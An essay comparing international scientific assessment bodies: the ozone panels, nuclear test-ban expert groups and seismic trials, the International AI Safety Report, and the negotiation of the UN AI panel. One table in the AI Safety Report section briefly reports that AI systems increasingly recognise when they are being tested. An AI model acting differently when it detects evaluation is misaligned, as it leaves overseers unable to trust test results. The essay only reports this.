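The subject partly explains this. The parties settled the goal early, and since 1990 they have mostly needed to know how quickly they could stop using a chemical and what would replace it. Engineers can answer those questions without deciding who is to blame or what a life is worth, the questions that stalled the climate panel. There were also few producers to regulate. In the 1980s DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes too.

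Poorer countries needed money to act on the panels' advice, since a report that a substitute was available was of little use to a government that could not afford it. China and India joined the treaty only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. The conditions also support one another, because governments can more easily accept a phase-out date when a substitute exists and admit a violation when stopping it costs little.

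Governments also keep the decisions when they leave the text to experts, so they give up less than it seems. During the Kigali meeting, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported the technology panel's estimate that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. They had reason to doubt the estimate, because a significant part of the previous budget had gone unspent, but they did not have to persuade the experts to lower it. A government that dislikes the panel's figure can leave it in the report and bargain for a different one, so it has less reason to fight over the text than it would in the climate panel.

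## Nuclear testing: when it is enough that the rivals take part

In the 1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons. A test ban therefore needed far fewer signatures than the ozone treaty, but from governments that expected each other to cheat. Over four decades these governments used three scientific bodies, whose membership ranged from eight countries to several dozen.

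### Fallout and the UN radiation committee

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man aboard died. Scientists soon argued over how much harm fallout, the radioactive debris from tests, would do worldwide. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if atmospheric tests continued. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted weapons development, thought smoking would shorten lives far more. In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, published a report on fallout. Critics widely dismissed it as a biased justification of testing, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

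In November 1955, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted unanimously for a scientific body to collect, evaluate and publish information on radiation, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1955). That body, UNSCEAR, began with 15 member states and now has 31. The original members included the three countries that tested nuclear weapons and others, such as India, Japan and Sweden, that did not test them but were exposed to fallout. Governments give UNSCEAR data and can request reports, but they do not approve the text.

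The committee adopted its first report unanimously in June 1958. It found that fallout had so far exposed people to much less radiation than natural sources did, but that even the smallest doses might cause genetic harm. The second report, in 1962, concluded that there was no effective way to protect people from worldwide fallout, so a permanent end to testing would benefit present and future generations. Since both superpowers had scientists on the committee, neither could easily dismiss that conclusion as the other's propaganda.

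In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The UN Information Service in Vienna claims that UNSCEAR's two reports laid the scientific grounds for this partial ban. Historians of the negotiations emphasise other causes. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), credits the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with pushing both sides towards an agreement. Richards and Zavales add that measured fallout rose sharply that year, and that American strategists had less use for the very large warheads that had to be tested in the air. UNSCEAR probably made the danger of fallout harder to deny, but there is little evidence that its reports decided the outcome.

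Pouget and colleagues think UNSCEAR can work without government approval partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the topics of safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. They expect the same arrangement to work less well for AI.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

UNSCEAR could explain why tests should stop, but a government also had to know whether it would catch a rival that kept testing in secret. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle this before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but eventually agreed.

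Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, but in practice there were two sides. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for American intelligence officers, Scoville reports that the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegates read out papers the Soviets had apparently prepared and contributed nothing of substance.

The two sides agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals and debris would reveal most tests in the air. Soviet delegates had relied on theory to estimate how far away instruments could pick up the sound. Three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter distances, and the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. The Soviets had also resisted letting aircraft carrying foreign observers collect debris over a country's territory, because they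 feared spying. After several weeks, apparently spent waiting for instructions from Moscow, they accepted that such flights might sometimes take place.

Underground tests were the hardest to identify. If the debris stays buried, the only distant sign of a test is a tremor, and earthquakes often produce similar tremors. The experts knew one way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every measuring station. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations. But the first movement from a small explosion is easily lost in background noise, so the experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations, which meant placing them close together.

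The number of stations required depended on the smallest explosion that governments wanted to identify. The Western side calculated that identifying explosions of one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet side proposed about 100. They compromised on a plan from William Penney, the head of the British delegation, for 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. The plan would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

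The experts called this system "workable and effective", and treaty negotiations opened on 31 October. But their estimates for underground tests relied on a single nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957.

### Two readings of the same data

The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviets that the new data suggested the Geneva system would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. The experts met again in November and December 1959 to examine the data but could not agree on how to interpret it.

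The dispute was mainly about how strong a tremor a given explosion causes. Seismologists measure this strength on a logarithmic scale of magnitude. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the lower an explosion's magnitude, the more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. Barth gives each side's formula, in which Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons.

| | American experts | Soviet experts |
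|---|---|---|
| Formula for magnitude | 3.65 + log Y | 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton test | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than a 1-kiloton test | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The formulas nearly agree on large explosions but imply very different workloads for small ones. The experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000 earthquakes a year, and each side had since moved away from that figure in the direction that suited its government.

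The Soviet and American scientists got different formulas because they disagreed about which measurements to trust. The Soviets left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings, as well as stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using all the measurements. Both sides had scientific arguments for their choice. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. The records contain no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to disagree.

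The Americans turned out to be much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

Part of the trouble was that only one side had data from underground nuclear tests, since the Soviet Union did not hold its first until October 1961. Although both rivals took part in the talks, each had to take the other's measurements on trust. In March 1960 the Soviet Union reported that 660 tons of ordinary explosives, set off underground in Kirgizia, shook the ground as strongly as a five-kiloton nuclear test would in Nevada. This was an early hint that the same explosion can cause a stronger tremor in some regions than in others. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept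 the report because the Soviets had given no confirming details. His caution was reasonable, but later research suggests that the report was correct.

### Why the experts' agreement did not bind governments

The two governments had sent their scientists to Geneva for different reasons. Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant to find out whether a treaty was possible. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat, but the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

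In 1959 the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report almost as a contract, while the Americans considered it a provisional estimate that new data could overturn. A scientific correction looked like a broken promise because the governments had not agreed on how to revise the report.

The experts could estimate how many tremors would go unexplained, but they could not say how much risk of cheating a government should tolerate, so they could not settle how many inspections a treaty needed. Early in 1963 Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and support there for a complete ban was doubtful.

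The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air and under water, which the experts had agreed were fairly easy to detect, and allowed them underground, where the experts had not agreed on detection. It also banned tests in space, although the experts had made no firm recommendation on detecting them there. It set up no inspections, because each country would watch the others with its own instruments. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

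A complete ban faced other obstacles besides doubts about detection. Richards and Zavales calculate that by the late 1960s seismologists could already do what the United States had asked for in 1963, but governments took almost 30 more years to agree on a treaty.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After one such meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that the work needed a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025), who took part for Italy, tells how this led to the Group of Scientific Experts.

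The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the main forum for arms control talks, set up the group on 22 July 1976 to design a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. All members of the conference could join, and other countries could ask to. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, attended in the first two years. China had joined by 1986.

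The group avoided the subjects that had divided the experts in 1959. Some delegations tied its work to progress on a test-ban treaty, while others considered this outside its remit. The group recorded both views in a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), as the forum was by then called, and continued its work. In August 1991 it reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it had still not addressed how to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, although its name included the task of identifying seismic events. It concentrated on collecting data that everyone could use, so that each government could draw its own conclusions.

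The group also shared the work between the two sides of the Cold War. Five study groups did much of the drafting, and three of them paired a scientist from a Western country with one from the Soviet bloc. The group adopted its main reports by consensus but let countries attach their own technical findings, which the others did not have to endorse.

Instead of arguing over one country's tests, the members ran three worldwide trials, mostly with natural earthquakes.

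| Trial | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October–14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | 22 April–9 June 1991 (main phase) | 34 | 60 | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Third | January 1995–February 2000 | 45 by 1996, later over 50 | 42 primary and 85 auxiliary in early 1996 | Arlington, Virginia |

In the first trial, stations sent only brief measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, over the network that weather services use. Most of the procedures worked, but coverage was uneven. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) shows that more than half of the stations delivered data at least 95% of the time. No more than 60% of the data from South America, Africa and New Zealand arrived. The rate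 was 9% for Egypt's station and 1% for Colombia's. The group had planned a fourth data centre in Peru, but there was too little time to prepare it and the country's communication lines could not carry the traffic.

The second trial added recordings of the waves themselves, which improved the lists of seismic events, especially the estimates of depth, which can help rule out an explosion. But the four centres often disagreed, and only about 40% of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four. More than half of the signals the stations sent in could not be matched to any event. About half of the stations were in or around Europe.

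For the third trial the group used a single centre with an international staff. After a year, Ringdal (1996) reported in *Monitoring a CTBT* that one centre could handle the data, and that in areas with enough stations the network detected events about as well as theory predicted. The network could not yet locate events as precisely as planned. It had also taken much longer than expected to recruit countries, and many needed money or technical help. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary, so he was partly assessing his own work.

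When negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, the mandate required diplomats to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. The 1996 treaty provided for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and most of the proposed primary stations were already taking part in the third trial. The treaty's networks for detecting radioactive debris and sound in the air and oceans follow the same model. The trial's software went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna.

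*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a complete ban alive when governments had little or no interest in one. The group did better than the experts of 1959, but it also had 20 years instead of a few weeks and far better instruments, and the Cold War was over by the end. The trials did produce something the 1959 meeting lacked, a body of measurements that the rivals had collected together.

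### Including everyone and including adversaries

An adversary-inclusive body needs to include only the states whose interests are most opposed on the question, so it can be smaller than a universal one. The Conference of Experts was adversary-inclusive with eight countries, and two would have done almost as well. A nearly universal body can still lack an important adversary, as the climate panel has done since the United States withdrew.

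Acceptance by adversaries does the most to make a finding credible, as Thompson's argument about endorsements implies. Once American and Soviet scientists both accepted that a network could detect a test, the agreement of a dozen allies of either side would have given a third country almost no further reason to believe it. The same applies to agreements that only a few states have to carry out. These might include some on military AI, which the UN AI panel's mandate excludes.

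Other countries were useful for different reasons. Sweden provided both of the group's chairmen and a data centre that belonged to neither bloc. The network needed stations in Africa and South America, and the first two trials were weakest where those stations were missing. A body that has to measure something all over the world needs wide membership for technical reasons, regardless of its effect on legitimacy.

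### The states left out

One objection to a small membership is that states left out of an agreement may refuse to follow it later. France was part of the Western team at the 1958 conference but had no seat in the treaty talks that followed. It exploded its first bomb in Algeria in February 1960, and the Soviet Union used French testing as one of its excuses for resuming its own tests in 1961. Neither France nor China signed the 1963 treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

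But a seat on a scientific body would probably not have changed their minds, because both wanted nuclear weapons and had to test them. India is better evidence. It proposed an international study of radiation in 1955, joined UNSCEAR at the start and sent experts to the first session of the Group of Scientific Experts, but it still blocked consensus on the test-ban treaty in August 1996. Its objections were mainly about disarmament and its own security, and no agreement on seismology could have met them.

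Waiting for every country to join would also have delayed the 1963 treaty, which stopped atmospheric tests by the three countries that had carried out nearly all of them. It was open for others to sign. Scientific bodies can likewise start small and grow, as UNSCEAR did. New members can check old measurements with their own instruments, but they have less reason to accept a threshold or an inspection quota that others chose without them.

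These answers are strongest when few states can cause the harm, as with nuclear tests. If dozens of states could cause it, an agreement between two rivals would leave most of the danger in place.

The 1996 treaty, by contrast, cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up. After India rejected the text, supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. Thirty years later the treaty was still not in force, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). Its monitoring network nevertheless operates provisionally.

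## The International AI Safety Report

Like the Geneva conference of 1958, the International AI Safety Report started with a limited number of countries that included the main rivals. The United States and China both attended the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the project began, and each nominated an expert to advise on it. Unlike the seismologists, the writers had only months, and AI kept changing while they wrote.

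### One chair and about thirty advisers

The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the first report's scope, writers and wording. Governments nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which had to meet at least twice for each report and commented on drafts. If the members could not agree on a passage, the chair decided, and anyone who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

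When the UK government published these rules, it wrote that bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. But they differ from the IPCC's rules on the central question of whether one member can hold up the text. A single government can hold up a sentence in the IPCC's summary, while a member of the advisory panel can at most have their disagreement noted.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, followed much the same procedure. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the advisory panel reviewed the combined text. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. The rules do not provide for review editors like the climate panel's.

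The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) hosts the secretariat, which collects the panel's comments, coordinates the changes, and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Britain therefore has some opportunity to influence the report, though it has no formal say over the findings.

In 2024 the government nominees included an official from the US Department of Commerce, Britain's chief scientific adviser, several professors and, for Japan, a Sony executive. Of the 32 members who saw the near-final interim report, only the Irish one recorded a dissent. The silence of the other 31, including the American and Chinese nominees, suggests that they found the text acceptable. It is still much weaker evidence of government agreement than approval in the climate panel, because a professor who doesn't object to a sentence has not committed a ministry to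 it.

Sources need not be peer-reviewed, since the field moves faster than journals do, but they must be of high quality. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), gives criteria for quality. For example, a source should make an original contribution, describe its methods clearly, acknowledge their limits and deal fairly with objections. It should also have been influential among scientists, but a very recent paper has had little time to gain such influence.

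### A report every year, and updates in between

| Edition | Published | Interval | Experts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 6 months after the commission | 75 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 8 months after the interim report | 96 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | About 9 months after the full report | A smaller writing group |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 1 month after the first update | A smaller writing group |
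| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 12 months after the first full report | More than 100 |

The first full report came out about a month after the British government's target of the end of 2024. Planning for the second ran from February to July 2025, and the report considered evidence published before December. It came out about two months after that cut-off and about a year after planning began, whereas even an ozone assessment takes almost two years.

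A year between reports was still too long, because significant changes in AI could happen within months and sometimes weeks, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. That update covered new capabilities and their risks. The second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title, covered safeguards.

### From a benchmark to a sentence

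The International AI Safety Report's treatment of one measurement, how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, gives an idea of its technical depth. Researchers measure how long each of a set of programming and reasoning tasks takes a human, then give the tasks to an AI system and work out the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the system's "50% time horizon". It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them.

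The first Key Update reported that the best systems had gone from handling 18-minute tasks to handling tasks of more than two hours within a year. It said a similar trend might hold for other skills, such as operating a computer by reading the screen, though systems did worse at these and the evidence was weaker.

Four months later, the second full report said that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The two-hour figure is higher because it is for tasks that agents could complete only half the time. A system that fails that often needs somebody to check all its work, so the stricter measure is probably closer to what an official wants to know. It also makes progress look slower, with a little more than a threefold improvement in a year, compared with about sevenfold by the looser measure.

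The first update also explains why high test scores can mislead. By then, the best systems solved more than 60% of the problems in a well-known collection of real programming tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024. But one analysis found that up to 35% of the text the models produced matched the collection word for word, a sign that they had memorised some of it during training. On another test, designed to prevent this, the best system solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. The 2026 summary reduces this to a warning that performance is "jagged", with failures at some seemingly simple tasks.

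The half-hour figure was still soon out of date. The second report forecast that systems would complete well-defined programming tasks of several days by 2030 if progress continued at the same rate. By December 2026, ten months after publication, the strongest systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

On the most serious risks, the wording changed considerably between the interim report and the second full one.

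| Risk | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Criminals and groups linked to states actively use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | Several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices |
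| Loss of control over AI | Current systems lack the ability | They still lack it, but are improving at relevant skills and more often recognise that they are being tested |

The change on biological weapons is smaller than it may seem. The 2024 report found no clear evidence that AI helped more than an internet search would. The 2026 report said only that companies had been unable to rule this out and had added safeguards. The second Key Update names the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Readers in any country can confirm that the three companies said this, but cannot check whether their tests were sound.

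### Disagreement among the experts

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree and, where they do not, to explain why. The interim report mostly described camps, such as experts who thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome and others who thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. A minister could not tell from this how many experts were in each camp or which camp had the better arguments. In a closing note, Bengio promised that the next report would sometimes be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were.

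The second full report has more on this, including forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence. But the scenarios range from stagnation to accelerating progress. The report is right not to claim more certainty, though a range this wide leaves governments in much the same position as the players in Magdeburg who did not know where the threshold was.

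Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may be unprepared for serious harm. This describes the difficulty fairly, but governments can quote it to support either waiting or acting.

Some readers might also discount the warnings because the chair, Bengio, has said for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival. His choice of colleagues helps counter this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who are well known for doubting the more dramatic forecasts, served as a writer and a senior adviser respectively. Their involvement would reassure sceptics more if they had signed the conclusions, but according to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of the chair.

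### What the report leaves out

The International AI Safety Report has always been about risks. It mentions that AI is useful in medicine, science and education, but does not weigh those benefits against the dangers. It covers only general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, and leaves out systems built for a single purpose, such as software that screens job applicants or guides a weapon.

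In 2024, Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the advisory panel, objected that the interim report's tone was excessively negative. He feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked that later editions cover the effects of AI on education and democracy, the regulations that might help, and human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission.

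The second edition took the opposite approach on several of these points. After wide consultation, it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It left human rights and other broad concerns to bodies such as the UN AI panel. There are good grounds for this, since a short report on the least certain questions is easier to keep current and other bodies can deal with the rest. But the interim report had a section on the "AI divide" between countries with the computing power to build advanced systems and those without it, and Bengio had wanted more on the subject. The second edition has no such section, although the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, in one of its forewords, calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

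*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the related criticism that the first full report, at nearly 300 pages, dealt mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. The report itself found that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. The paper considers this unsurprising, since technical measures are not usually meant to deal with the setting in which people use a system. The second edition partly answers the criticism with sections on institutional problems and on how societies can absorb and recover from harm.

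### Who takes part

The 2026 advisory panel had members from 29 countries, so 164 of the UN's 193 member states had none. Seventeen of the 29 belong to the OECD, and only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are in Africa. The writing team is even less geographically diverse, since nearly all its members who list an institution work in North America or Europe, though the senior advisers include researchers in Brazil, Chile and China.

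This is a problem of relevance as well as fairness. Bengio and colleagues note that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They warn that risks may take different forms in different places. A writer in Nairobi would be better placed than one in Oxford to identify them, and a panel member who comments on a finished draft can make only a limited contribution.

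Bengio excluded company representatives from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan nominated someone from Sony. The 18 companies and other industry organisations that reviewed the draft of the second full report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

Reviewers can correct mistakes, but the report still rests on published evidence. The report notes that developers have reasons to withhold important information. The published rules mention governments' confidential material as a limit on how open the process can be, but they set out no way for companies to submit theirs. An OpenAI reviewer who knew of an unpublished test result could hint that a sentence was wrong, but the writers would have nothing to cite. Other readers could not check evidence submitted in confidence, and it would probably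 favour the countries where the companies are based.

### The American refusal

An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the first advisory panel, and the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* still included a nominee from the department in July 2025. The 2026 edition lists no US nominee. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

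The United States gave no public reason for declining to put its name on the report, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have disliked the content, or they may equally have been following a general policy, since the order to leave the IPCC had come only weeks before. Under the 2024 rules, a member who disagreed could have the objection printed, as Seoighe did, and readers could then judge it, whereas they cannot judge a refusal made without reasons.

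It is unclear what the United States was refusing, because the disclaimer also states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. However, the UK government's list describes panel members as people who will "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. An administration that disliked international discussion of AI risk had reason to avoid that duty, even if it accepted every finding.

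All the other countries on the 2024 panel stayed, including China. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, and the state-owned China Daily quoted Bengio and the lead writer, Stephen Clare, in its coverage. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. The American absence is easy to miss in the official description, which refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". The British think tank BISI, in its analysis *International AI Safety Report 2026*, took this to mean more than 30 countries plus three organisations. On Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the actual figure of 29 countries and the three organisations.

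The American refusal weakened the report's persuasiveness more than its technical depth. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other American universities still helped write it, and the large American companies still reviewed it. But most of the leading developers are American, so the US government had as much reason as any to resist findings that might lead to strict rules. By Thompson's reasoning about endorsements, other governments would therefore have learned more from US agreement than from anyone else's. A Chinese official can hardly dismiss the report as American propaganda now, but also cannot cite it as evidence of what the United States accepts.

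### Summits and the search for a host

Governments have mostly used the report at summits. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The second edition's launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), presented it as material for the Delhi discussions. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview before that summit, the report's chair expected no treaties from Delhi but thought such meetings helped governments coordinate informally. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* describes one such conversation, in which Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, discussed AI safety with Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore.

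Some governments also share the findings domestically. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), for instance, presents the first full edition and names the Australians who contributed.

The report's influence is much harder to trace in the text of laws or agreements, though this may be weak evidence about its quality. The report makes no recommendations, and a legislator who finds a useful study in it can cite the study instead. Timing also matters, because the IPBES assessment reached biodiversity negotiators when they had new targets to write, while there were no treaty talks on advanced AI for this report to inform. Ministers at a summit can welcome it without deciding anything.

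The report also has no permanent host. When the first full edition came out, the UK government (2025) said it had agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on a suitable long-term international host, but it set no deadline. A year later, the British institute still supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the second edition, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, supplied the other five. The arrangement has worked so far, but it depends on one government's money and largely on Bengio himself. Mila has announced that he now also co-chairs the UN AI panel.

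## How the UN scientific panel on AI was designed and appointed

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the UN AI panel, which Bengio co-chairs, does not depend on one government. The idea came from a temporary advisory group that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in 2023. The group spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions lacked a scientific basis, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments took up the group's proposal for a panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. They still had to decide who would choose the experts and whether governments would have any say in the panel's work.

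### Six versions of a resolution

Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in New York in January 2025. Their first outline, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed an ambitious role for the panel, which would give early warning of fast-moving technologies and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity.

A full draft, the "zero draft", followed in March. Under it, Guterres would appoint 20 experts to run the panel, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to help them, with the same number from each of the UN's five regional groups. In *ICC Response to Zero Draft modalities*, the International Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business federation, welcomed the small expert committee because it could work quickly. The chamber also asked for a clear statement that the panel would do no new research, and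 the final text confines the panel to existing research.

The drafts changed most on who would choose the experts and how governments would deal with them afterwards.

| Version (2025) | Who chooses the experts | Governments' regular contact with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Guterres appoints 20; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Suggestions passed on from the Global Dialogue |
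| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them nominated by states | A "Plenary on AI", twice a year |
| Second revision, early June | The Assembly, from a closed list by Guterres, who must consider states' nominations | One exchange of views a year |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with no more than two experts per nationality | Up to two exchanges a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, without the nationality limit or the duty to consider states' nominations | Up to two exchanges a year |
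| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with both restored | Up to two exchanges a year |

Governments would have had the most influence under the first revision, summarised in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Plenary on AI, a new offshoot of the General Assembly, would have discussed the panel's work, given it input and elected half of the committee that appointed the experts. Within about three weeks, the second revision had dropped both the plenary and the committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. It also dropped a lesser way to influence the panel that was in the two earlier drafts, under which the chairs of the Global Dialogue would have told the panel what participants wanted it to study.

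Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, describes the dispute behind these changes. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and it wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer states strongly opposed any channel that governments might use to influence the panel.

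Oweke took one side in this dispute, but the drafts and the speeches at the resolution's adoption fit the account. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", and Denmark's, speaking for the European Union, stressed that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. The bloc did gain something on nominations, since the final text required Guterres to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

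Keeping governments out affects some countries more than others. A rich country with strong universities and large AI companies can expect its researchers to do well in an open competition and its publications to be cited often in the reports, whatever its diplomats do. A country with few AI researchers has little influence beyond its vote in the General Assembly. Brazil and Mexico had similar reasons for taking the climate treaty to the Assembly in 1990.

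### What the resolution requires

Members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, so they do not represent a government or an employer. They elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, and one co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. No more than two members may share an employer or other affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

Besides the annual report, the panel can issue thematic briefs, which are short reports on one subject, whenever it thinks they are necessary. Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. However, they let the panel respond between annual reports to a field that changes within months.

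Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The second revision had only encouraged them to do so. But the resolution has no procedure for acting on a disclosure, so the panel would have to write its own version of the ozone experts' rules on excluding a colleague.

Governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they did so on 19 June 2026, according to a UN transcript. Unlike the parties to the ozone treaty, they cannot make the panel answer a particular question.

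The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, a meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that this arrangement could create travel and visa problems for some participants.

The Dialogue's outcome is uncertain. The first revision of the text provided for the General Assembly to adopt a declaration on AI governance, and the fourth revision, in July, still provided for governments to negotiate one. The final text leaves the panel with no treaty talks to inform. Instead, the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

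### The military exclusion

The Global Digital Compact already covered only the non-military domain, but governments tightened the wording during the talks. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* points to an explicit clarification in June that the resolution concerned non-military AI. The fourth revision extended this clarification to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept the extension.

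The resolution does not define "military purposes", and military uses are hard to separate from civilian ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal, a company's security team or an army. The panel can presumably assess the first two uses, and it could describe what the model can do without mentioning the third. But it cannot openly assess how AI might affect a war or a nuclear crisis.

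Rival powers have the most reason to distrust each other's claims on those subjects, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over underground tests, so they might benefit more from shared findings there than on, say, AI in schools. But the large military powers would probably not have let the resolution through if it had opened their weapons programmes to a UN panel.

### A secretariat without a budget and a panel without rules

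Guterres had to arrange the panel's support "within existing resources and mandates", so the resolution gave it no new money. The General Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, as long as the contributions were made public.

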